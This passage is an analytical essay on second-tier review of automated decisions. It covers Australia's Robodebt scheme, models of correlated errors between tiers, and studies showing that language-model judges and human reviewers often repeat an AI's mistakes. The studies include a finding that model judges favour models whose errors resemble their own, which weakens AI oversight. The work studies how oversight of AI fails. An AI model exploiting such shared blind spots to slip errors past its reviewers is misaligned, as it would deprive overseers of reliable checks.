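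A judge can also be wrong about whether an error is isolated. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), because nobody had updated a database, police arrested a man on a warrant that was no longer valid. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly because it did not consider the mistake systematic. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* questions how the justices could have been sure of that.

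The same post describes a case that turned out better. New York's medical examiner used secret software to interpret mixed DNA samples. After a defendant objected, a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the code. Outside experts found serious flaws in it, and the office stopped using the program. One objection was enough because it led to an inspection of the software, and the office acted on the findings.

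### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the second tier found the fault but the agency did not act. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in 2016. It looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains how it worked. Kyrou was then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that heard appeals against the debts.

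Many benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period. Robodebt took total earnings from tax records and spread them evenly. Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. If the tax record covers the whole year, the system assigns her $500 in each of the 26 two-week periods and counts half of her earnings as unreported income.

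She then had to disprove this. If she didn't reply, or her explanation didn't satisfy the department, it demanded the money back and added a 10% "recovery fee". The law required the department to use her actual fortnightly income, except as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches by hand, and only the most suspicious ones. According to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), the scheme increased the number of debts from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. It can't have kept up that pace, since it raised a total of 794,000 false debts, against 526,000 people. The government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion (all sums here are in Australian dollars).

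### Who knew that the method was unlawful?

According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, government lawyers told Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation. Kyrou describes in-house advice from December 2014 that reached the same conclusion. The government then started the scheme without changing the law.

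By the end of 2016, the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism. The Royal Commission that later investigated it said, in a passage quoted in the Australian Government's response, that by early 2017 it had become apparent that the scheme was probably illegal.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend. It replied in writing, but left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department's lawyers concluded that it had no grounds for a challenge.

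The senior official who ran the department's internal reviews never read the key robodebt ruling. She explained that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission also found that nobody told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings.

Other officials understood what the rulings meant, so ignorance at the top was only part of the explanation. One warned that leaving a ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box", according to the Goulburn Post. An internal recommendation in May 2018 was against challenging another ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

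The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people over these events. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017 (Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling and in the same month that the Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel the averaged debts, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

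### Why the rulings did not spread

Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the second tier usually recognized the error. But even if each of the 431 decisions had canceled a debt, that would have been only about one debt in 1,800.

Few people reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 got there. Former minister Shorten, in *Don't feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*, counts 4,339 tribunal reviews "related to" Robodebt, or about one for every 180 debts. Shorten's count is probably broader, since Carney's covers only cases whose files showed signs of averaging. People had to complete two internal reviews before going to the tribunal, and the department sometimes avoided making the formal decision they needed to go further.

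Those who did reach the tribunal had private hearings, and the tribunal did not publish the results. A person with the same problem could not cite an earlier ruling because she had no way to know about it. The department knew about Carney's ruling and, as a litigant, had a duty to tell the tribunal about it in later cases, but it did not.

The department could have asked for a second hearing before the tribunal, which would normally have produced a published decision. Carney told the Royal Commission that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened an important policy. It never did so in Robodebt cases. It accepted each loss and kept averaging everyone else's income, on the ground that some tribunal members still allowed the practice. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the department "felt free to reject the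 reasoning" in the rulings.

This strategy makes sense for an agency that wants to keep a profitable error. Giving up only 431 debts protected several hundred thousand others. Badawi and Baker's model helps explain why it worked. In the model, trial courts change course because the appeals court publishes its opinion, but here the losing side could decide whether an influential opinion would exist.

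Undoing the scheme was harder because the department had not marked which debts involved averaging. To count the tribunal cases, staff had to search the files by hand for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously steady. They could not do this for the internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people complained, lost at that stage and gave up. An automated system can avoid this problem with little extra work by recording which rule and which software version produced each decision.

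### Making corrections spread

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish those rulings. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* extends the first recommendation to every agency whose decisions the tribunal can review.

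Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024 with one that has stronger powers. Its president must report recurring problems to ministers and agencies, and must publish rulings with significant legal or policy consequences. The president can also send an important case to a panel of two or three members, including at least one of the most senior. The agency must take part in that case. Other members, apart from judges, must take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases.

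Kyrou thinks the new tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He accepts that the department could still have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle the case. The tribunal could then choose another case, but an agency that kept settling could delay a ruling for some time.

An early test went fairly well. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong payment fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, and the president of the new tribunal reported the problem as the tribunal's first systemic issue. But the new tribunal did not detect that an automated system had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments since 2022. The department responsible for that system eventually found the fault itself.

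Carney considers the reforms necessary but insufficient, because the tribunal can only report patterns that appear in its cases, and very few wrong decisions reach it. Even when a fault is recognized, it may not be fixed. British judges found a similar fault in how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treats irregular earnings, but the government argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

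### A sound system or an individual appeal?

Hundreds of successful appeals did not stop Robodebt, so people may need a right to a reliable system more than a right to appeal. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues for such a right, and for enforcing it through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. One of its examples is MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS labeled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, about 85% of them wrongly.

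The essay's best argument is that appeals could worsen a bias if the people it favors are also better able to appeal. Suppose software predicts exam grades and favors students at wealthy schools. Their families are also better able to contest a low grade, and nobody contests one that is too high. Appeals could therefore widen the gap the software created, whereas an audit could measure the bias and lead the developers to remove it.

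In the essay's own example, about 44% of fraud findings were false when people worked with MiDAS, roughly half the rate of the software alone. This points against the essay's claim, based on research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, that adding human review to a statistical tool tends to increase errors. Neither rate is acceptable, and the two groups of cases may have differed, but the figures don't support removing the people.

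The essay says people are owed a "well-calibrated instrument". In the narrow statistical sense, a system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 applicants a 90% chance of being ineligible and refuses them all. If it is perfectly calibrated, 100 of them qualify. An audit would find nothing wrong with the probabilities, but those 100 people would still have no money. The essay means a broader standard, which also covers how many errors a system makes and who suffers them. But any standard a real system can meet will leave some people wrongly refused.

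Individual cases can also reveal faults that an audit would miss. An auditor who checked Robodebt debts against the department's instructions would have marked many as correct, because the software averaged income as its designers intended. Carney and other tribunal members found the fault because they asked whether the law allowed the method.

The argument for a reliable system therefore gives agencies good reason to spend money on fixing the system when errors repeat, but little reason to give up appeals. Fixing a rule does not correct the 2,000 unrelated errors in the running example, and it does not by itself refund money an agency has already taken. The right to a reliable system and the right to appeal work best together, when one person's successful appeal obliges the agency to look for everyone else with the same problem.

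### Mistaken corrections also spread

A second-tier decision that changes the rule for 3,000 cases can create 3,000 errors if it is wrong. Suppose the software was right about the one-off payments and a reviewer wrongly reversed one refusal. The reversal does little harm if it applies only to that case, but if the agency rewrites the rule to match, it will wrongly approve 3,000 people, none of whom has reason to complain. With $5,000 at stake in each case, the mistake would cost $15 million, while fifty more reviews before the change would cost $50,000.

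A mistaken precedent causes similar damage in Badawi and Baker's example. If the appeals court misjudges the case at 0.7 and declares the defendant not liable, the trial court will find every defendant up to that point not liable. Three cases in seven then end wrongly, compared with two in seven before the appeals court intervened. The mistake may also last, because in earlier work they cite, a court with limited resources decides cases close to a precedent without examining them afresh.

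Robodebt could have gone wrong in this way too. About a fifth of the tribunal's decisions on averaging accepted it, some perhaps properly, since the law allowed it in rare circumstances. If the tribunal had picked one of its averaging decisions at random and made it binding, the risk of entrenching the method would have been about one in five. If three members had instead decided by majority vote, each judging independently with the same one in five chance of accepting averaging, the risk would have been about 11%.

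Developers can test a correction more thoroughly than a court can test a precedent. They can apply the new rule to old cases, list every decision that would change, and have reviewers examine a random sample before notifying anyone. If 3,000 refusals would become approvals and reviewers disagree with 20 of the first 50 they examine, the new rule needs more work.

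## When does the second tier miss the same errors as the first?

In most of the examples so far, the second tier corrects 90% of the first tier's errors, whatever their cause. But a reviewer who corrects nine in ten ordinary errors may miss nearly all the errors of one kind if she reads the same file as the first tier, follows the same guidance or has already seen the software's answer. How many errors get past both tiers depends on how strongly the tiers' errors are correlated.

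### How correlation lowers the correction rate

Suppose each tier, deciding alone, gets a share p of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both tiers are wrong in p² of cases. The correlation φ (phi) measures how far the real figure departs from this. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the tiers are always wrong together. The joint errors can exceed p² by at most p(1 − p), and φ is the fraction of that maximum that actually occurs:

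P(both wrong) = p² + φp(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives the chance that the second tier is wrong when the first is. The correction rate is one minus that chance:

s = (1 − p)(1 − φ)

The same reasoning gives the wrongful reversal rate, r = p(1 − φ). With p = 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation (φ) | Both tiers wrong | Correction rate (s) | Wrongful reversal rate (r) | Tiers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
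| 0 | 1% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 5% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 2% | 96.4% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the net gain from review because s and r shrink in the same proportion. If reviewers hear 4,000 appeals and 40% of the decisions are wrong, the net gain falls from 1,200 to 600. The two tiers also agree more often, which may look reassuring even though neither has become more accurate.

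Reviewing random cases with an equally accurate second tier does not improve overall accuracy, even when the two tiers' errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0). In 4,000 random cases, the second tier would correct 360 errors but overturn 360 correct decisions. It helps only if someone, such as the person appealing, picks out the decisions that are likely to be wrong.

Shared errors do less damage when the second tier is much more accurate than the first. Suppose the first tier errs in 10% of cases and the second in only 2%, all of them cases the first tier also gets wrong. The second tier still corrects eight of every ten first-tier errors. Shared errors do the most damage when the two tiers are about equally accurate.

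### How alike are the mistakes of different AI models?

An operator might use a second AI model to check the first, hoping that the two won't make the same errors. Researchers have used several measures of how similar models' errors are, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models from companies including Google, Meta and Writer, the average was 60% on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

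These percentages can't replace φ in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. If the only possible decisions were "grant" and "refuse", two models that were both wrong would agree 100% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, which works as an informal second tier. If 20 employers ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the applicant was a poor match for the job.

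The measure closest to φ comes from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. For yes-or-no answers from two models with the same error rate, it equals φ if the models give answers without probabilities. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

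They also had nine models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasts instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The design effect from the previous section is 1 + 2 × 0.77 = 2.54 for three forecasters, so averaging all three is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent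 ones.

This correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. Still, the human crowd on Metaculus had about half the models' average squared error on the same questions, so a good part of the models' error was avoidable.

All these models are now out of date. But better models were found to make more similar mistakes, which gives little reason to expect their successors' errors to be more independent.

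### A cheap judge and three expensive ones

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a pairing of newer models that seemed unlikely to share errors. The cheap judge was Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe. It takes a text and a list of criteria and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The expensive judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer and cost 16 to 325 times as much.

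All four judged the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks with human verdicts. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots and essays by language learners. Rao and Callison-Burch split them into nine sets, seven of which mostly used graded scales.

The test used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident from each graded set, 84 in all. The other three models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would occur anyway, because a strict judge gives many low marks. But the expected rate was only 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label.

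The models repeated Jev's errors less often when Jev was less confident. Overall, they gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 58% to 68% of its errors, depending on the graded set. As second-tier reviewers, they would therefore have corrected at most 32% to 42% of Jev's errors, and fewer if they sometimes gave a different wrong answer.

The health advice set allows a rough estimate of φ because each of its criteria is either met or not met. Jev was wrong in about 23% of cases there, and the other models were wrong in about 25% on average. They repeated 56% of Jev's errors, which implies a φ of about 0.4. They corrected about 44% of Jev's errors, compared with about 75% if their errors had been independent of Jev's.

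### Why the cascade gained so little

Jev looked suitable as the first stage of a cascade. On six of the seven graded sets, its accuracy tended to rise with its confidence, so it could decide the high-confidence cases and refer the rest to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch used the verdicts they had already collected to calculate how such a cascade would have performed.

A cascade gives the language model's own answer in every case it refers. It can therefore beat that model only in the cases Jev keeps:

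gain over the language model = share kept × (Jev's accuracy − the model's accuracy, both on kept cases)

In one set of 299 judgments about chatbot dialogue, the best cascade kept Jev's judgment in 214 cases and referred the other 85 to Gemini. Among the 214, Jev was right and Gemini wrong in 10 cases, and the reverse was true in 6. The cascade therefore got four more cases right than Gemini alone would have, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. Gemini did much better than Jev on the 85 referred cases, but these didn't add to the gain over Gemini alone, because it would have judged them the same way without a cascade.

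Rao and Callison-Burch also chose the confidence threshold that scored best on the same cases they were grading. Even with this advantage, no cascade that started with Jev and passed cases to these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. But in the main test, a cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine sets, with little loss of accuracy on most of them.

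The savings and the small gains have the same cause. On every graded set, the second tier repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade does not refer those cases. Referring those errors would usually have produced the same wrong answer at a higher price.

Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, gave similar results. The language models repeated 87% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%. Its cascades gained at most 1.7 points.

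### Would a stronger reviewer help?

When Rao and Callison-Burch told the language models to reason for longer, the models repeated 97% of Jev's most confident errors. The companies' higher-priced models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) repeated 95%. With these as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge at either price by more than 1.7 points.

The test provides limited evidence about stronger reviewers, because two of the three higher-priced models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced, and none was a company's flagship. A far more accurate reviewer could still correct most errors, as in the 2% example.

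Combining the judges did not help either. The median grade from the three cheaper language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of the 84 cases.

### Perhaps the human labels were wrong

This study treats the labels as correct, but the people who assign them make mistakes and disagree. If a label is wrong and all the models are right, the models appear to share an error. On the six graded sets where several people had judged each text, the raters disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Some labels also depended on rounding, so an essay that received a 1 from one rater and a 2 from the other was labeled a 2.

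Noisy labels can't explain all of the repeated errors. On the health advice set, doctors had agreed unanimously in 11 of the 12 confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, yet the language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected. It is unclear how much of the repetition on the graded sets comes from noisy labels.

The raters may also have had information that the models lacked. They had each benchmark's instructions, while the models received shorter criteria. In all 12 of its most confident errors on the learners' essays, Jev gave the lowest possible grade. These errors may have arisen because the human raters were comparing the essays with those of other learners. The Decider was trained partly on labels from one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer2, where it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the language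 models.

A benefits office could have the same problem if experienced caseworkers know an exception that isn't in the manual. Two models that read only the manual would both refuse people who qualify under the exception. A better second model would not help until somebody wrote the exception down.

### People who see the AI's answer first

A human reviewer brings different experience to a case but often sees the software's answer before forming a view. People tend to accept an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

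*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in ordinary practice, because users might lose trust sooner in a real product that made so many errors.

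Experts can also miss errors when their task is to check for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If each objection reversed a decision, s would be 0.44 and r would be 0.10, and review would do more harm than good unless at least 19% of the reviewed decisions were wrong. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

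A cascade that ends with a person has a related weakness, because the AI's assistance can help the person least when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where its first choice was right. Where its first choice was wrong, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

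In an experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Many review systems similarly require an explanation to reverse a decision but only a click to confirm it. People in the experiment who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

### Does it help to judge first?

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply defer to it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were deliberately misleading.

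When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first got 53.5% of the answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. The judge-first group copied the bad advice completely in 26% of cases, and the other group did so in 47%. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65% and 66%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy from judging first.

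Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In some rounds, people saw its answer beside the photographs. In others, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer.

People corrected about 72% of the AI's errors when they saw its answer from the start, but only about 62% when they judged first. In 26% of the cases that the AI got wrong, people who judged first had already made the same mistake, so they had no disagreement to prompt a second look. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their correct answer 84% of the time. Each person saw only three AI errors in each kind of round, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

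Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Yan's trainees read a fluent argument that could change how they saw the whole problem, and those who judged first always read it afterwards. In the face experiment, the AI's advice was just "match" or "mismatch". Judging first may therefore matter more when the first tier gives a persuasive explanation, though neither study tested this directly.

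In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who consulted an AI first scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who worked alone before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Because the AI was good at these cases, the trial measured how well doctors use good advice more than how well they catch bad advice.

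The trial also showed that the doctor's answer can influence the AI. The researchers had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. An AI reviewer that receives the first decision along with the file may also be influenced by it, even if told to ignore it.

### Sharing errors without any contact

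Even people who never see the AI's answer can make the same mistakes as the AI, because some cases mislead nearly everyone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found this by reanalyzing ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

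The separate judgments were about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall. But when the AI was wrong, they were about 12 points less accurate than the judgments of people with AI advice, and 17 points less accurate than those of people working alone. The tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, while people who had reached the right answer themselves and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

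Those two percentages describe different groups. The 80% covers people who had already solved the case, while each tiebreaker was new to a case the AI had gotten wrong. The procedure performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and tiebreakers usually confirmed its correct answers. It is less attractive for a second tier meant mainly to correct the AI's errors, because the AI's wrong answer counts as a vote.

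Errors may also coincide because AI models learned biases from human writing. In Spiro's forecasting study, human forecasters before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 tended to be too optimistic on the same topics as later AI models (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covers only five topics, though, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

Spiro also tested whether forecasters had begun to copy AI errors. For 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts from before November 2022 with its first forecasts after February 1, 2023. The crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the AI models' later predictions. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, Spiro found no significant AI influence.

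This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. ChatGPT had been out for only about two months at the second date, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. An overworked reviewer who sees a recommendation in every file may behave differently.

### What EU law requires of a human reviewer

Three EU laws require human involvement in automated decisions, but none of them makes the reviewer decide independently.

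Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This can make the review more independent if the person provides facts that the software didn't have. But the article doesn't specify what the reviewer must look at, or when the reviewer may see the software's answer.

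Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide appeals against their moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. A moderator who sees the software's verdict and agrees with it after a few seconds could arguably satisfy this wording. Article 21 lets users take disputes to outside bodies, which must be independent of the platform. Their independence removes a financial reason to side with the platform, but a body that sees the same limited evidence can still make the same mistake.

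Article 14 of the AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems. People must be able to oversee the system effectively, understand its limits and override it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that these people be enabled to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, because Kokje and colleagues warned their participants that the AI could be wrong, and those who saw its answer from the start still accepted more than a quarter of its errors.

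Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent judgment for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. But both may know what the system concluded, and the rule doesn't cover checks that people are who they claim to be, like those in the face-matching experiment.

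These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for real human oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and their careers must not suffer if overrides slow the work. Their training should include cases that the system got wrong, and they should see its confidence and limits when they decide. This last condition conflicts with having reviewers judge the case first, unless they record their own view before they see the system's. The other conditions make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the system, but they still need some reason to think it is wrong.

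### Giving the reviewer different evidence

Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 errors in the running example occur because the software misreads pay stubs. A reviewer who sees only the extracted income figures can't correct any of them. If she corrects 90% of the other 3,000, her overall correction rate is 54%. If she could see the original pay stubs, the rate could return to 90%. Similarly, Hawk-Eye was a good second tier in tennis because its cameras did not depend on what the line official had seen.

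An AI can help people find evidence without giving them its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with people checking facts, on questions where the AI was unsure. When the AI's verdict was right, seeing only the evidence it had found raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64% with the evidence and 62% without, so the evidence did no measurable harm. No other form of help in the study improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. However, the AI still chose what people read, so they would probably also miss any document it overlooked.

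Something similar seems to work in court. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, so a clerk's check may be the only protection against a bad claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages in debt cases. People using it made 62% fewer errors than people working unaided when checking the balance of the debt, and 48% fewer when checking the debtor's address. They also worked about a quarter to a third faster. This comparison does not measure how many of the assistant's own errors they caught.

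### Using a reviewer with different training

Buying the second model from another company seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' two sets of exam questions, models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for other factors, and most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies.

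Training the second model on what the first gets wrong is more promising. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend designing new decision models to be right where language models fail, and the Decider's results on HelpSteer2 suggest that suitable labels can make a large difference. But developers need to know what the errors are before they can train on them, and records of successful appeals leave out errors that nobody appealed.

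Practice on cases the software got wrong might encourage in human reviewers some of the skepticism that helped people in *Bias in the Loop*. But a reviewer who is skeptical of everything will also reverse more good decisions, so the practice cases should include some that the software got right.

### Paying for independent judgment

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer prevents deference, but doesn't help with cases that mislead both people and software. It works best when reviewers also have different evidence from the AI's, so they can notice what the AI missed. Some cases where the reviewer and the AI agree are also worth checking again, because most of the missed corrections in the face-matching experiment were in cases like these.

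Independent review also uses more capacity if another person has to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A highly accurate tiebreaker improved the results considerably, so tiebreaking is a good use of senior staff.

If a third of cases need a tiebreaker, staff who could do 4,000 ordinary reviews can complete only 3,000 independent ones. Ignoring wrongful reversals, independent review then corrects more errors in total only if it raises the correction rate by more than a third. Judging cases before seeing the AI's answer raised the rate by 43% among Yan's trainee teachers, which would be enough. In the face-matching experiment it lowered the rate, so staff would correct more errors if they saw the AI's answer from the start.

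## What do appeal and audit figures reveal about the first tier's error rate?

Outsiders can rarely observe a first tier's error rate. They usually have an overturn rate, an accuracy figure from the operator's own audit, or both, and the two can seem to conflict. In April 2026, a US Department of Veterans Affairs official told Congress that the department's disability decisions were about 94% accurate. Yet when veterans asked for a review by a more senior employee, the reviewers sent back 35% of the decisions in the 2026 fiscal year, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*. Both figures may be correct, because they measure different things.

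### One overturn rate, many error rates

Suppose a benefits office refuses 30,000 people, 3,000 of them appeal, and the second tier reverses 1,200 refusals, an overturn rate of 40%. Even if the second tier never makes a mistake, the first tier's error rate depends on how many of the 27,000 uncontested refusals were wrong.

| Share of uncontested refusals that were wrong | Total wrong refusals | Error rate among refusals |
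|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 4% |
| 10% | 3,900 | 13% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 40% |
| 60% | 17,400 | 58% |

The overturn rate matches the error rate only if people who appeal are as likely to have a good case as people who don't. If everyone with a good case appeals, as in Shavell's model, the error rate is 4%. If obstacles mainly stop people with good cases from appealing, the error rate can exceed the overturn rate. None of these figures includes wrongful approvals, which almost nobody appeals.

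### New evidence and different standards

As with the insurance denials, some reversed decisions were right given the evidence the first tier had. Veterans can choose between a new claim with more evidence and a "higher-level review" of the existing file. Hennings (2026), in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, reports that VA granted 48% of the new claims and 24% of the higher-level reviews in fiscal year 2025. These figures count benefits granted, whereas KSL's 35% counts decisions sent back for more work. Because veterans choose their route, the gap between these rates is only a rough measure of the effect of new evidence. But Hennings, a former judge who now represents veterans, warns against concluding that half of the first decisions were wrong. Lawyers generally can't help with a claim until VA has decided it once, so the best evidence often arrives after the first decision.

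The second tier may also apply a different standard. A veteran who loses again can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals and then to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. The Board replied that the court fully reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. The overturn rate is either about 80% or well under 1%, depending on whether sending a case back counts as overturning it.

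About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned poor explanations. Hennings cites research showing that the Board often reaches the same result again and explains it better. In those cases the first decision was defective, but its outcome was not necessarily wrong.

Audits raise the same question of what counts as an error. VA's inspector general estimated that 38% of 47,300 disability decisions about painful scars contained at least one error, according to Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026). The agency answered that only 7 of the 60 errors in the sample had led to a wrong payment. The inspector general's own projection was 920 overpayments, or about 2% of decisions, so one audit supports an error rate of either 38% or 2%. (The agency also offered a figure of 0.015%. It divided the seven payment errors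 by all 47,300 decisions, as though every decision that the auditors had not read was correct.)

### More automation and more returned cases

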